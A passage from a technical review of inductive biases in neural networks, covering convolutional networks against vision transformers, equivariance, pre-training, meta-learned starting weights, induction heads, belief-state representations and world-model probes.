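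The artificial images were an easy case because they had exact shift symmetry and were in unlimited supply. Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million training images of 20 × 20 pixels, or 100,000 per pixel, to show the filters tiling the image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The filters were also similar but not identical, and the network had to store each copy separately.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

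A vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, but it still has some. It converts each patch of the image, often 16 × 16 pixels, into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every patch. It then updates each patch's list with information from all the other patches through *attention*, a weighted average in which the network computes the weights from the patches' contents. The network therefore still ties its weights across patches, but its layout does not favour nearby patches over distant ones.

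Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). After pre-training on about a million labelled photographs, it did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. After pre-training on 300 million, it did better, and needed roughly a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same accuracy on later tasks. Hybrids that put convolutional layers in front of the transformer did slightly better than the transformer alone when little computation was used, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

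This suggested that enough data makes the convolutional assumptions unnecessary, but later convolutional networks weakened the case. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the ResNet design, and the new network was at least as accurate as similarly sized transformers after pre-training on ImageNet-22K, a set of about 14 million photographs. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) pre-trained convolutional networks on some four billion labelled images. The best network reached 90.4% on the standard ImageNet test, and the networks as a group matched published results for transformers with similar computing budgets. Smith and colleagues did not train the transformers themselves, so small differences in procedure could favour either side. Still, much of the transformer's early lead seems to have come from comparison with an older convolutional design.

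Built-in locality can also greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 88.56% on ImageNet. The largest transformer of 2020 had reached 88.55%, but it was 2.3 times as large and was pre-trained on 23 times as many images. Its pre-training images had noisier labels, so the factor of 23 probably overstates the reduction.

In 2026 the better architecture still depended on the task. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans and tested them on 108 tasks. The convolutional network was better at segmentation (marking the exact outline of an organ or tumour). It was also the only pre-trained model in the comparison to beat nnU-Net, a convolutional system trained from scratch on each dataset. The transformer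 was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar scans and writing reports, and its lead was clearest when the encoder was frozen.

Harsy and colleagues conclude that pre-training increases the differences between architectures. Their segmentation result, which covers 34 datasets, supports this well, but their classification result is less clear. Both networks learned by reconstructing hidden parts of scans, which may suit transformers better. An earlier convolutional model, pre-trained by a different method, had an average classification score of 0.749, against 0.748 for the transformer (1 is perfect), although its average rank across datasets was worse.

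### Whether built-in equivariance still pays

Equivariance to rotation is useful for molecules because rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it. Some networks guarantee equivariance by design, while others learn it approximately by training on randomly rotated copies of the data, a method called *augmentation*. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had the symmetry built in, but AlphaFold 3 dropped it and relied on augmentation. According to *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry has become common in molecular work, partly because exact equivariance takes computation and engineering time.

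Transformers turn out to be well suited to learning rotations. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small ones to classify objects represented as sets of points. In the first layer, leaving out a normalisation step, the attention between points xᵢ and xⱼ depends on a score

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ,

where training determines the matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points. For any rotation R, (R xᵢ)ᵀ(R xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ xⱼ, so the scores do not change when the object turns. With 16 rotated copies of each object, the trained networks' attention did stay nearly constant under rotation. The networks also coped fairly well with larger shifts, rotations and changes of scale than they had met in training. Combinations of these were harder to learn. Transformations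 that change angles, such as shearing, needed many more copies and still gave worse results.

Learning a symmetry from data can still take more computing than building it in. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained equivariant and ordinary transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact. When data were limited, augmentation made up for the ordinary transformers' missing symmetry, given enough passes through the data. But the equivariant transformers did better at every computing budget tested.

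Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the gap can even grow with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict molecular energies and forces from up to 34 million examples. In each case the error fell with the amount of computation C approximately as

error ≈ F · C^(−γ),

where F is a constant. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.40 for the one with the most detailed equivariant features. At these rates, halving the error takes about 130 times as much computation for the first network and less than 6 times as much for the second. Augmentation prevented overfitting when the unconstrained network reused a small dataset, but it left the exponent at about 0.14. So did an extra penalty for breaking the symmetry.

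The four networks differ in other ways too, but the exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh only gave the best network more detailed geometric features. A more serious limitation is that every model was small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, and none was pre-trained on a separate task. The results are therefore evidence against relying on data augmentation to teach symmetry, but they do not test whether large-scale pre-training could close the gap.

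*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that, for small organic molecules, an equivariant network improved faster with more data than an augmented version of the same network, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with the fewest examples. This result runs against the expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

### Pre-training on the task's own data

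Researchers often compare architectures by training each one from random weights. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) shows that this can greatly exaggerate the differences between them. The paper used Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 items. Transformers' poor results on this benchmark had motivated several specially structured alternatives.

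The best known of these is S4, a *state space model*. It reads a sequence u and updates an internal state x:

xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ, yₙ = C xₙ.

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

yₙ = Σₖ Kₖ uₙ₋ₖ, with Kₖ = C Aᵏ B,

which is a convolution with a filter as long as the sequence. The designers of S4 gave A a special form and special starting values so that Kₖ decays slowly with k. Items far apart can then influence each other from the start of training.

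Amos and colleagues gave each network a round of pre-training on the task's own training inputs, without labels or outside data. They hid some of the items, half of them for images and 15% for text, and trained the network to fill them in. Then they fine-tuned it on the labelled task. The average accuracies over the six tasks were:

| Network | From random weights | After pre-training |
|---|---|---|
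| Transformer | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

Pre-training shrank a gap of almost 12 points to less than one. Amos and colleagues also report substantial gains in a compute-matched comparison, so longer training alone does not explain the benefit. Pre-training helped more when data were scarce, with relative gains for S4 of up to 30% on reduced training sets.

"Never Train from Scratch" tested how much of S4's special design pre-training can replace. Trained from random weights, a simpler model with a diagonal state matrix averaged 77% on four tasks, compared with 83% for S4. After pre-training, the two averaged 83.4% and 84.5%. In one task, the model receives a 128 × 128 image as a single line of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two points. The filters S4 learned in pre-training had peaks whose spacing corresponded to the image's width, so the network had learned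 the two-dimensional layout from the flattened image.

Pre-training did not remove every difference between the architectures. On spoken word recognition, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.5%, but S4 reached 96.5%. On estimating breathing rate from heart and pulse signals, it made the transformer slightly worse, an example of negative transfer. Pre-training replaced the hand-designed rule for how quickly the influence of earlier items fades, but all these networks kept some weight tying, since state space models use the same filter at every position and transformers process every item with the same weights.

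### Learning the starting weights directly

McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to find starting weights that let a network learn artificial languages from few examples. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. They drew a language from a Bayesian model that favours languages with short definitions, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings, and measured the copy's error on others. They then adjusted the original starting weights to reduce that error, and repeated the process 25,000 times. After further training on English, the network also handled recursion, where phrases nest inside phrases, better than a standard network.

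Whether this transfers the Bayesian model's prior is in dispute. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prior normally penalises unlikely hypotheses throughout learning, whereas prepared weights only set the starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for 6 to 15 passes, at least for small training sets. When Well and colleagues extended this to about 55 passes, the networks began to overfit, and their errors on new strings rose.

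They also tested the language whose strings are some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted where a string ends only for strings with up to 38 A's, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule for any length.

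Even if the starting weights are not a prior in this sense, they are still an inductive bias. The results on longer strings matter more because they show that the network had learned a useful tendency but not the exact rule behind it. They do not show how far a network with random starting weights would have got, so part of the success up to length 38 may still be due to the preparation.

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether good starting weights can make different architectures behave alike. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. For each type they tried 16 combinations of depth and width, chose the best on validation tasks and trained it further, and they did this ten times. Their method learns the starting weights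 θ and a separate step size for each weight, collected in α. On a new task the network takes one step,

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Meta-training chooses θ and α to make the error of θ′ on further examples from the same task as small as possible on average. Because it tunes α as well, the study cannot credit its results to the starting weights alone.

The first task was to learn a rule, such as "red and striped", about 16 objects that vary in colour, shape, size and pattern. The networks received the objects either as images or as four binary digits. With five examples and random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73% across architectures and input formats. With meta-learned starting weights, accuracy after a single step was higher and fell in a narrower range, from 82% to 86%.

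In the second task, the networks had to learn a remainder function, such as n mod 7, from noisy examples with n between 0 and 99. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd divisors up to 39 and tested on even ones up to 40. After ten training steps with 20 examples, networks that started from random weights had a mean squared error of about 5 to 35, depending on architecture and input format, while those that started from meta-learned weights had an error of 0.9 to 2.5.

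The third task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each network saw five examples of each of 20 new characters and then had to classify more examples of them. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The last column below shows the results when meta-training covered only ancient alphabets.

| Network | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned, all training alphabets | Meta-learned, ancient alphabets only |
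|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning narrowed the gap between the transformer and the convolutional network from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM remained far behind, so the range across all four types did not shrink. When meta-training covered fewer kinds of writing, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34. The convolutional network's assumptions about images do not depend on the alphabet. The transformer had learned to recognise characters well, but its bias was more closely tied to the alphabets used in meta-training.

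The hardest test was a version of the remainder task with divisors from 1 to 20 in meta-training and 21 to 40 in testing. Every network had an error below 0.3 on familiar divisors but above 50 on new ones, where some errors exceeded 100. Always guessing the average remainder for each divisor would give an error of roughly 80. The meta-learned networks did worse than the same networks after ten training steps from random weights, in every combination of architecture, input format and number of examples.

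The LSTM that read binary digits had the lowest error on familiar divisors, at 0.018 with 100 examples. On new divisors it had the highest, at 113, compared with 22 from random weights. Those 100 examples covered every number in the range, so the network had almost all the information it could need. Plots of a similar LSTM, which read images and had 20 examples, show it fitting curves that resemble those for the smaller divisors from meta-training. The meta-learned networks had only one step to adapt, and more steps might have corrected some of the error.

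## What next-token prediction makes a network compute

Unlike meta-learning, next-token prediction does not optimize the network for later tasks. Whatever the network learns has to come from the prediction objective, the architecture and the data.

### The loss and its minimum

Let s be a context (the items so far) and w a possible next item. Write p*(w|s) for the true probability that w follows s, and p(w|s) for the probability that the network gives. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average of −log p(w|s) over contexts and the items that follow them:

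L(p) = E[ −Σ_w p*(w|s) log p(w|s) ],

where E averages over contexts. Adding and subtracting log p*(w|s) splits the loss in two:

L(p) = E[ −Σ_w p*(w|s) log p*(w|s) ] + E[ Σ_w p*(w|s) log( p*(w|s) / p(w|s) ) ].

The first term measures how unpredictable the source is, and the network cannot change it. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted distributions. It is never negative and is zero only if the two agree in every context that occurs. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at p = p*. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora build their analysis on this fact in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020).

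If the true probability of heads is 5/6, a network that predicts 5/6 has an average loss of about 0.45 (with natural logarithms), and one that predicts 1/2 has an average loss of about 0.69. A network that predicts 1 has an infinite average loss, because tails sometimes comes up.

The minimum also constrains what happens inside the network. At position n, the network turns the sequence so far into a list of internal numbers, φₙ = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and its final layers compute the prediction from φₙ alone. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, connect this to a relative of ordinary sufficiency. A statistic S is *predictively sufficient* if

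p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | S(x₁, …, xₙ)).

A network that minimizes the loss must have a φₙ with this property, since otherwise it would make the same prediction for two histories that require different ones. Nobody has to specify the statistic beforehand, but the training sources determine what information it must contain.

Suppose each training sequence comes from a different two-outcome Markov chain, with transition probabilities drawn uniformly at random. The best prediction then comes from counting transitions, which gives heads a probability of 5/6 after HTHTHTHTHT. A network that recorded only the number of heads could not match these predictions, so a network has to compute the transition statistics to reach the minimum loss.

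To predict the next flip, a network needs only the counts of transitions out of the current outcome. But if that flip is heads, the following prediction depends on the transitions out of heads. In HTHTHTHTHT, tails followed heads all five times, so the probability of tails becomes (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 6/7. A network that reads one item at a time and cannot look back has to store all these counts. A transformer can return to the earlier flips and count again at each position, so any one φₙ can contain less information.

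Edelman and colleagues followed small two-layer transformers as they learned this task. At first the networks gave every outcome the same probability. They then used the frequency of each outcome in the sequence, which is the head-counter's statistic, for a long time before switching quickly to transition counts. Networks trained on chains whose frequencies carried no information reached the transition solution sooner, even when tested on the original chains, which suggests that the simpler statistic had slowed learning. The minimum of the loss describes where training may end up, but a network can spend a long time using a worse summary.

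### The induction circuit

These networks count transitions with a pair of *attention heads*, the units in a transformer that each compute one attention-weighted average. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a pair completes a repeated pattern, for example by continuing "a b c a b" with c.

The first head works in an early layer. At every position it attends to the position just before and copies that token into the current position's internal numbers, next to the token already there:

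| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | b |
| 4 | a | c |
| 5 | b | a |

The second head, the *induction head*, works in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is b, and the head attends to earlier positions whose copied token is b, in this case position 3. It then copies the token at position 3, c, which raises the predicted probability of c.

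Two layers are necessary because the second step depends on the first. Without the copying, a head at position 5 could find the earlier b at position 2, but the numbers there contain nothing about the c that came next. Edelman and colleagues found that one-layer transformers failed to learn the transition solution.

The circuit works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. If the current token has appeared several times, the head averages over everything that followed it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) writes the output for a possible next token w as

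(number of times w followed the current token) / (number of times anything followed the current token).

On HTHTHTHTHT this gives heads a probability of 4/4 = 1, which risks an infinite loss. The best prediction of 5/6 needs the extra "+1" for each outcome, and D'Angelo and colleagues show how a transformer can supply it. Many language models put a special start marker before every sequence. The induction head can give this marker a fixed share of its attention, which the network spreads evenly over the possible outcomes. For coin flips, their formula becomes

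p(heads) = (e^κ/2 + e^β c + c′) / (e^κ + e^β N + N′).

Here N is the number of earlier flips that came after the same outcome as the current one, and c is how many of them were heads. N′ and c′ are the corresponding counts for flips that came after the other outcome. Training sets β, which controls how strongly the head prefers matches, and κ, which controls attention to the start marker. If β is large and e^κ = 2e^β, the formula approaches (c + 1)/(N + 2), which is 5/6. With a smaller β, the head also gives some weight to flips in the wrong context, which helps when exact matches are rare and the contexts resemble one another. In the experiments, networks with a start marker learned to use it this way, and networks without one relied on partial matches.

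It is harder to establish how much of a large language model's behaviour depends on such circuits. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed in the same short period in which the networks became much better at *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier, the improvement came earlier too. In small attention-only networks, removing the heads removed most of the ability, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

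Later experiments support a role for induction heads, but their results differ on how large it is. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but removing the strongest one had a clear effect in only some of them. Removing the non-attention block in the same layer did at least as much damage. A model may have several heads that do the same job, so removing one is a weaker test than removing all.

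Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that language models also have heads that copy whole words made of several tokens and help translate words. When they disabled the ordinary induction heads, which copy single tokens, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### Hidden states and belief states

In a Markov chain of coin flips, the state that determines the next probabilities is the latest flip, which an observer can see. Many other sources have a state that an observer can only infer. In a *hidden Markov model*, the source moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example that repeats three steps forever: emit 0, emit 1, emit 0 or 1 at random. Someone who starts reading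 in the middle does not know which step comes next.

The best an observer can do is to keep a *belief state*, the posterior over the hidden states given the symbols so far. Write it as a row of probabilities η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. After the observer reads x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

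where multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1. For the three-step source, this gives:

| Symbols read | Probability that "emit 0" is next | Probability that "emit 1" is next | Probability that "emit random" is next | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
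| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After either history, "0, 1" or "1, 0", the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2. But if that symbol is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 for the first history and 1 for the second. A network that reads one symbol at a time and stores only the probability of 1/2 cannot distinguish the two cases. To minimise its loss over the whole sequence, it has to keep all the information about the past that helps predict any part of the future.

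This proof covers recurrent networks, which can access the past only through their current internal state. The implication is less obvious for transformers, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, because a transformer can access earlier inputs directly. To test whether transformers keep belief states anyway, they trained small ones on data from hidden Markov models. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the network's *residual stream*, the list of numbers, kept at each position, to which every layer adds its output.

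For a source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the final layer, even for activations held out of the fit. Shuffling the pairing of activations and belief states collapsed the pattern to a point.

A second source had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next-symbol probabilities. The network represented those states differently, although it did not need to do so to predict the next symbol. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), and the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of 0.31. However, the regression worked only on the activations of all layers together, and the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between states. Features taken from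 a single layer of a frozen encoder could therefore miss information that the network had computed.

These sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols. The full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store it only in compressed form. The experiments show that the information is present but don't show that the network uses it. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation of the belief states, since Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without one.

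*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six open language models with billions of weights. The researchers gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, without further training. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and the model. The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that held the belief state. Predictions stayed about as good when the replacement was a suitable belief state but became much worse when it was an unrelated one, which is evidence that the models use this information.

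Balcells and colleagues could often extract better predictions from the middle of a network than the network itself gave. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically matched the accuracy of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The researchers had selected sources that the models predict well, so the results do not show how often belief states appear in general.

Zhang and colleagues describe what the network's internal numbers, φₙ, should contain for three kinds of data. If the order of the items carries no information, as with independent flips of one coin, a perfect predictor's φₙ is a sufficient statistic for the source's unknown parameters. If the source has hidden states, φₙ need only contain the posterior over the next state. If there is a fixed list of hypotheses about the source, φₙ need only contain the posterior over those hypotheses.

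They tested each case with three-layer transformers and a simple linear readout, or *probe*. On draws from normal distributions with unknown mean and spread, the probe recovered the sufficient statistics, even when the typical mean and spread differed from those in training. After ten draws, it recovered the tenth value perfectly but the other nine only roughly, so the network had mostly kept the summary, even though its 128 internal numbers per position could in principle have stored the data. In the third case, the points in each sequence came from one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time when the possible edges were evenly spaced and 88.5% of the time when they were not.

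In the second case, with four hidden states, the probe identified the most probable next state about 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also probed for the state on the single most likely path through the whole sequence, and got 60%. They take the difference as a sign that the network specifically represents the predictively sufficient quantity. The comparison is a little unfair, because the most likely path depends on symbols the network had not yet read. The 60% figure rose to 81% when the network had read one more symbol.

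### From predicting words to classifying text

The argument so far covers what a network needs to predict more of the same kind of sequence. Saunshi and colleagues asked why the trained network should also help with another task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They answered that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. For a film review, a classifier can add the words "This movie is" after the text and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. More generally, it can multiply each word's probability by a weight and add up the results, and the sign of the total gives the class.

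This leads to a precise condition. Let v be a list with one weight per word in the vocabulary. A task is (τ, B)-*natural* if some v with no weight larger than B in size achieves a classification loss of at most τ when it uses the true next-word probabilities p*. No real language model has these probabilities. Suppose instead that a model's cross-entropy is within ε of the minimum. The theorem then says that the best linear classifier on the model's own probabilities has a loss of at most

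τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The number γ measures how well the pre-training text covers the task. It is the largest fraction for which every text s satisfies p_pretrain(s) ≥ γ · p_task(s). If film reviews like those in the task make up a thousandth of the pre-training text, γ is about 0.001.

The proof keeps the weights v that work for p* and bounds how much the classification loss can rise when the model's p replaces p*. The usual classification losses change no faster than the classifier's score, so bounding the average squared difference in scores is enough. On the task's texts, this average is at most 1/γ times the average over the pre-training text. The worst case is that all the model's errors fall on film reviews. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence, then limits the squared difference for each text to 2B² times the excess cross-entropy.

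The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With B = 10 and γ = 0.001, the second term falls to 0.1 only when ε is below 0.00000005, which is far closer to the minimum than a real model could be expected to get. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for models whose errors do not concentrate on the task. The theorem is more useful for identifying what matters: how well the model predicts, how well its training text covers the task, and how much the next words reveal about the answer. It also explains why adding a prompt such as "This movie is" helps. Without the prompt, words such as "good" are unlikely to come next, so the classifier needs large weights, which make B large.

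The researchers checked the sentence-completion idea on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without adding prompts:

| Method | Film reviews, 2 classes | News, 4 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Linear classifier on the probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Linear classifier on 768 frozen internal features | 87.5% | 90.7% |
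| Fine-tuning | 91.4% | 94.5% |

Thirty next-word probabilities, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, are enough to get most of the performance, which supports the idea. The frozen internal features perform even better, and the theory does not fully explain why. One plausible reason is that these features contain information about later words that the next-word probabilities leave out, as in Shai and colleagues' experiments.

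### When good prediction does not carry over

The theorem's condition can fail. In Othello, two different boards can allow the same next moves. If players choose at random among legal moves, the two boards have the same next-move probabilities, so no classifier based on those probabilities can tell which board has more black pieces. The network's activations may still encode the rest of the board, but a new task with few examples benefits only if fine-tuning tends to use that information.

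*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike a linear probe, it examines how a network generalises when it learns something new. The experimenter first specifies a *world model*, a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x), such as the board that results from a list of moves. They then create a small dataset by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that two inputs with the same state always have the same label. They fine-tune the network on this dataset and record its predictions m(x) for other inputs, then repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all.

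There is no single right answer for a state that the small dataset does not contain. But a network that generalises by state should give matching predictions to inputs that share a state, and unrelated predictions to inputs that do not. Two measures capture this:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB measures how well the network respects state, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Both measures are needed because a network that always predicts 1 respects state perfectly, while one that answers at random distinguishes states perfectly.

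They pre-trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. The table gives the two measures for these networks and for the same architectures with random starting weights. (Mamba and Mamba-2 are state space models.)

| Network | R-IB, random weights | R-IB, pre-trained | D-IB, random weights | D-IB, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
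| Simple recurrent | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Pre-training made every network except the transformer more consistent in how it treated the same board, but it made all five worse at distinguishing different boards. On an easier problem, where the state is one of five positions on a line, the pre-trained LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on these two measures and the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although both always predicted legal moves.

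Vafa and colleagues then looked at which boards the networks confused. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. For the simple recurrent network, the values were 0.52 and 0.80. All five networks showed this gap, so they were biased towards grouping boards by what can happen next, which is what they were directly trained to predict.

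A transformer might do this because it can recompute the board from the list of moves whenever it needs to. This cannot fully explain the gap, because the recurrent networks show it too and cannot look back at earlier moves. They must carry a good deal of information about the board to keep predicting legal moves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples evidently did not make full use of it.

Despite the low scores, pre-training helped the networks learn new tasks about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned them to predict, after every move, whether black or white had more pieces. The pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. When the task was to predict which half of the board held more black pieces, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Pre-training improved all five architectures on every such task. Random labels for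 whole boards are a much harsher test than a natural question about pieces, so someone deciding whether to pre-train should give the low scores on them less weight than these direct comparisons.

The researchers' other main experiment concerned planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in total, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the geometry of ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained them by a force

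F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The question was whether the network had a bias towards Newton's account.

After fine-tuning on simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true values as training data. Its predictions were poor, while a simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar training examples did well on the same data.

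In a larger version, they fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the simple method's predictions. Vafa and colleagues read this as a sign that the network uses piecemeal rules instead of one law. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because symbolic regression always returns a formula. The five odd results show that no simple law fits the predictions, but they need not describe anything the network computes.

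Another difficulty is that a network can predict a planet's orbit perfectly without inferring the planet's mass, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects the orbit. The force, however, depends on that mass. The simple method had an advantage because it received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the network two true force values for each test system, and by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which do affect each other's motion, but the results were still poor. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem altogether because they rescaled the forces within each orbit.

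In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to two design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with random starting values. The network therefore had to learn from data which bins are neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. A linear readout of position from the trained tokens had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a force that depends on them.

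With fewer bins, small networks learned a much better map. Networks given plain coordinates had no map to learn, but small errors built up from one prediction to the next until Liu and colleagues added noise to the training inputs. Plain coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

The other choice was how many earlier positions the network could use. With a long history, the improved network predicted orbits in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier points and continuing the curve. When Liu and colleagues restricted its attention to the most recent positions, its internal numbers came to represent Newton's forces. Both methods predict the next position well, so the loss differs little between them. Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They also chose the short window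 because they knew that, in Newtonian mechanics, the latest two positions are enough to determine the next one over a short time step, so the network learned the force from data only after people had built part of the physics into its architecture.

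## How pre-trained weights steer learning on a later task

When fine-tuning uses only a few examples of a later task, the solution it reaches depends on where the pre-trained weights start and how far they move.

### A search from a favoured starting point

A model with two weights shows how the starting weights affect the solution that gradient descent finds. The model's output is a·x₁ + b·x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the label 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The error has the same gradient for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. From a = b = 0 it ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.8, 0) it ends at (0.9, 0.1). For linear models in general, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights.

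The starting weights favor some solutions over others, but data can override this. Adding a second example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the label 0 forces a = 0 and b = 1 from any starting weights.

In a neural network, the starting weights also determine how strongly each later change affects the output. Close to the starting weights w₀, the network f is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

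If the weights stay close enough to the pre-trained weights w₀ throughout fine-tuning, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients ∇f(x; w₀). Pre-training has fixed these features, and fine-tuning only changes how much the network relies on each one. Researchers call this *lazy* learning. In *rich* learning, the weights move far enough for the features themselves to change.

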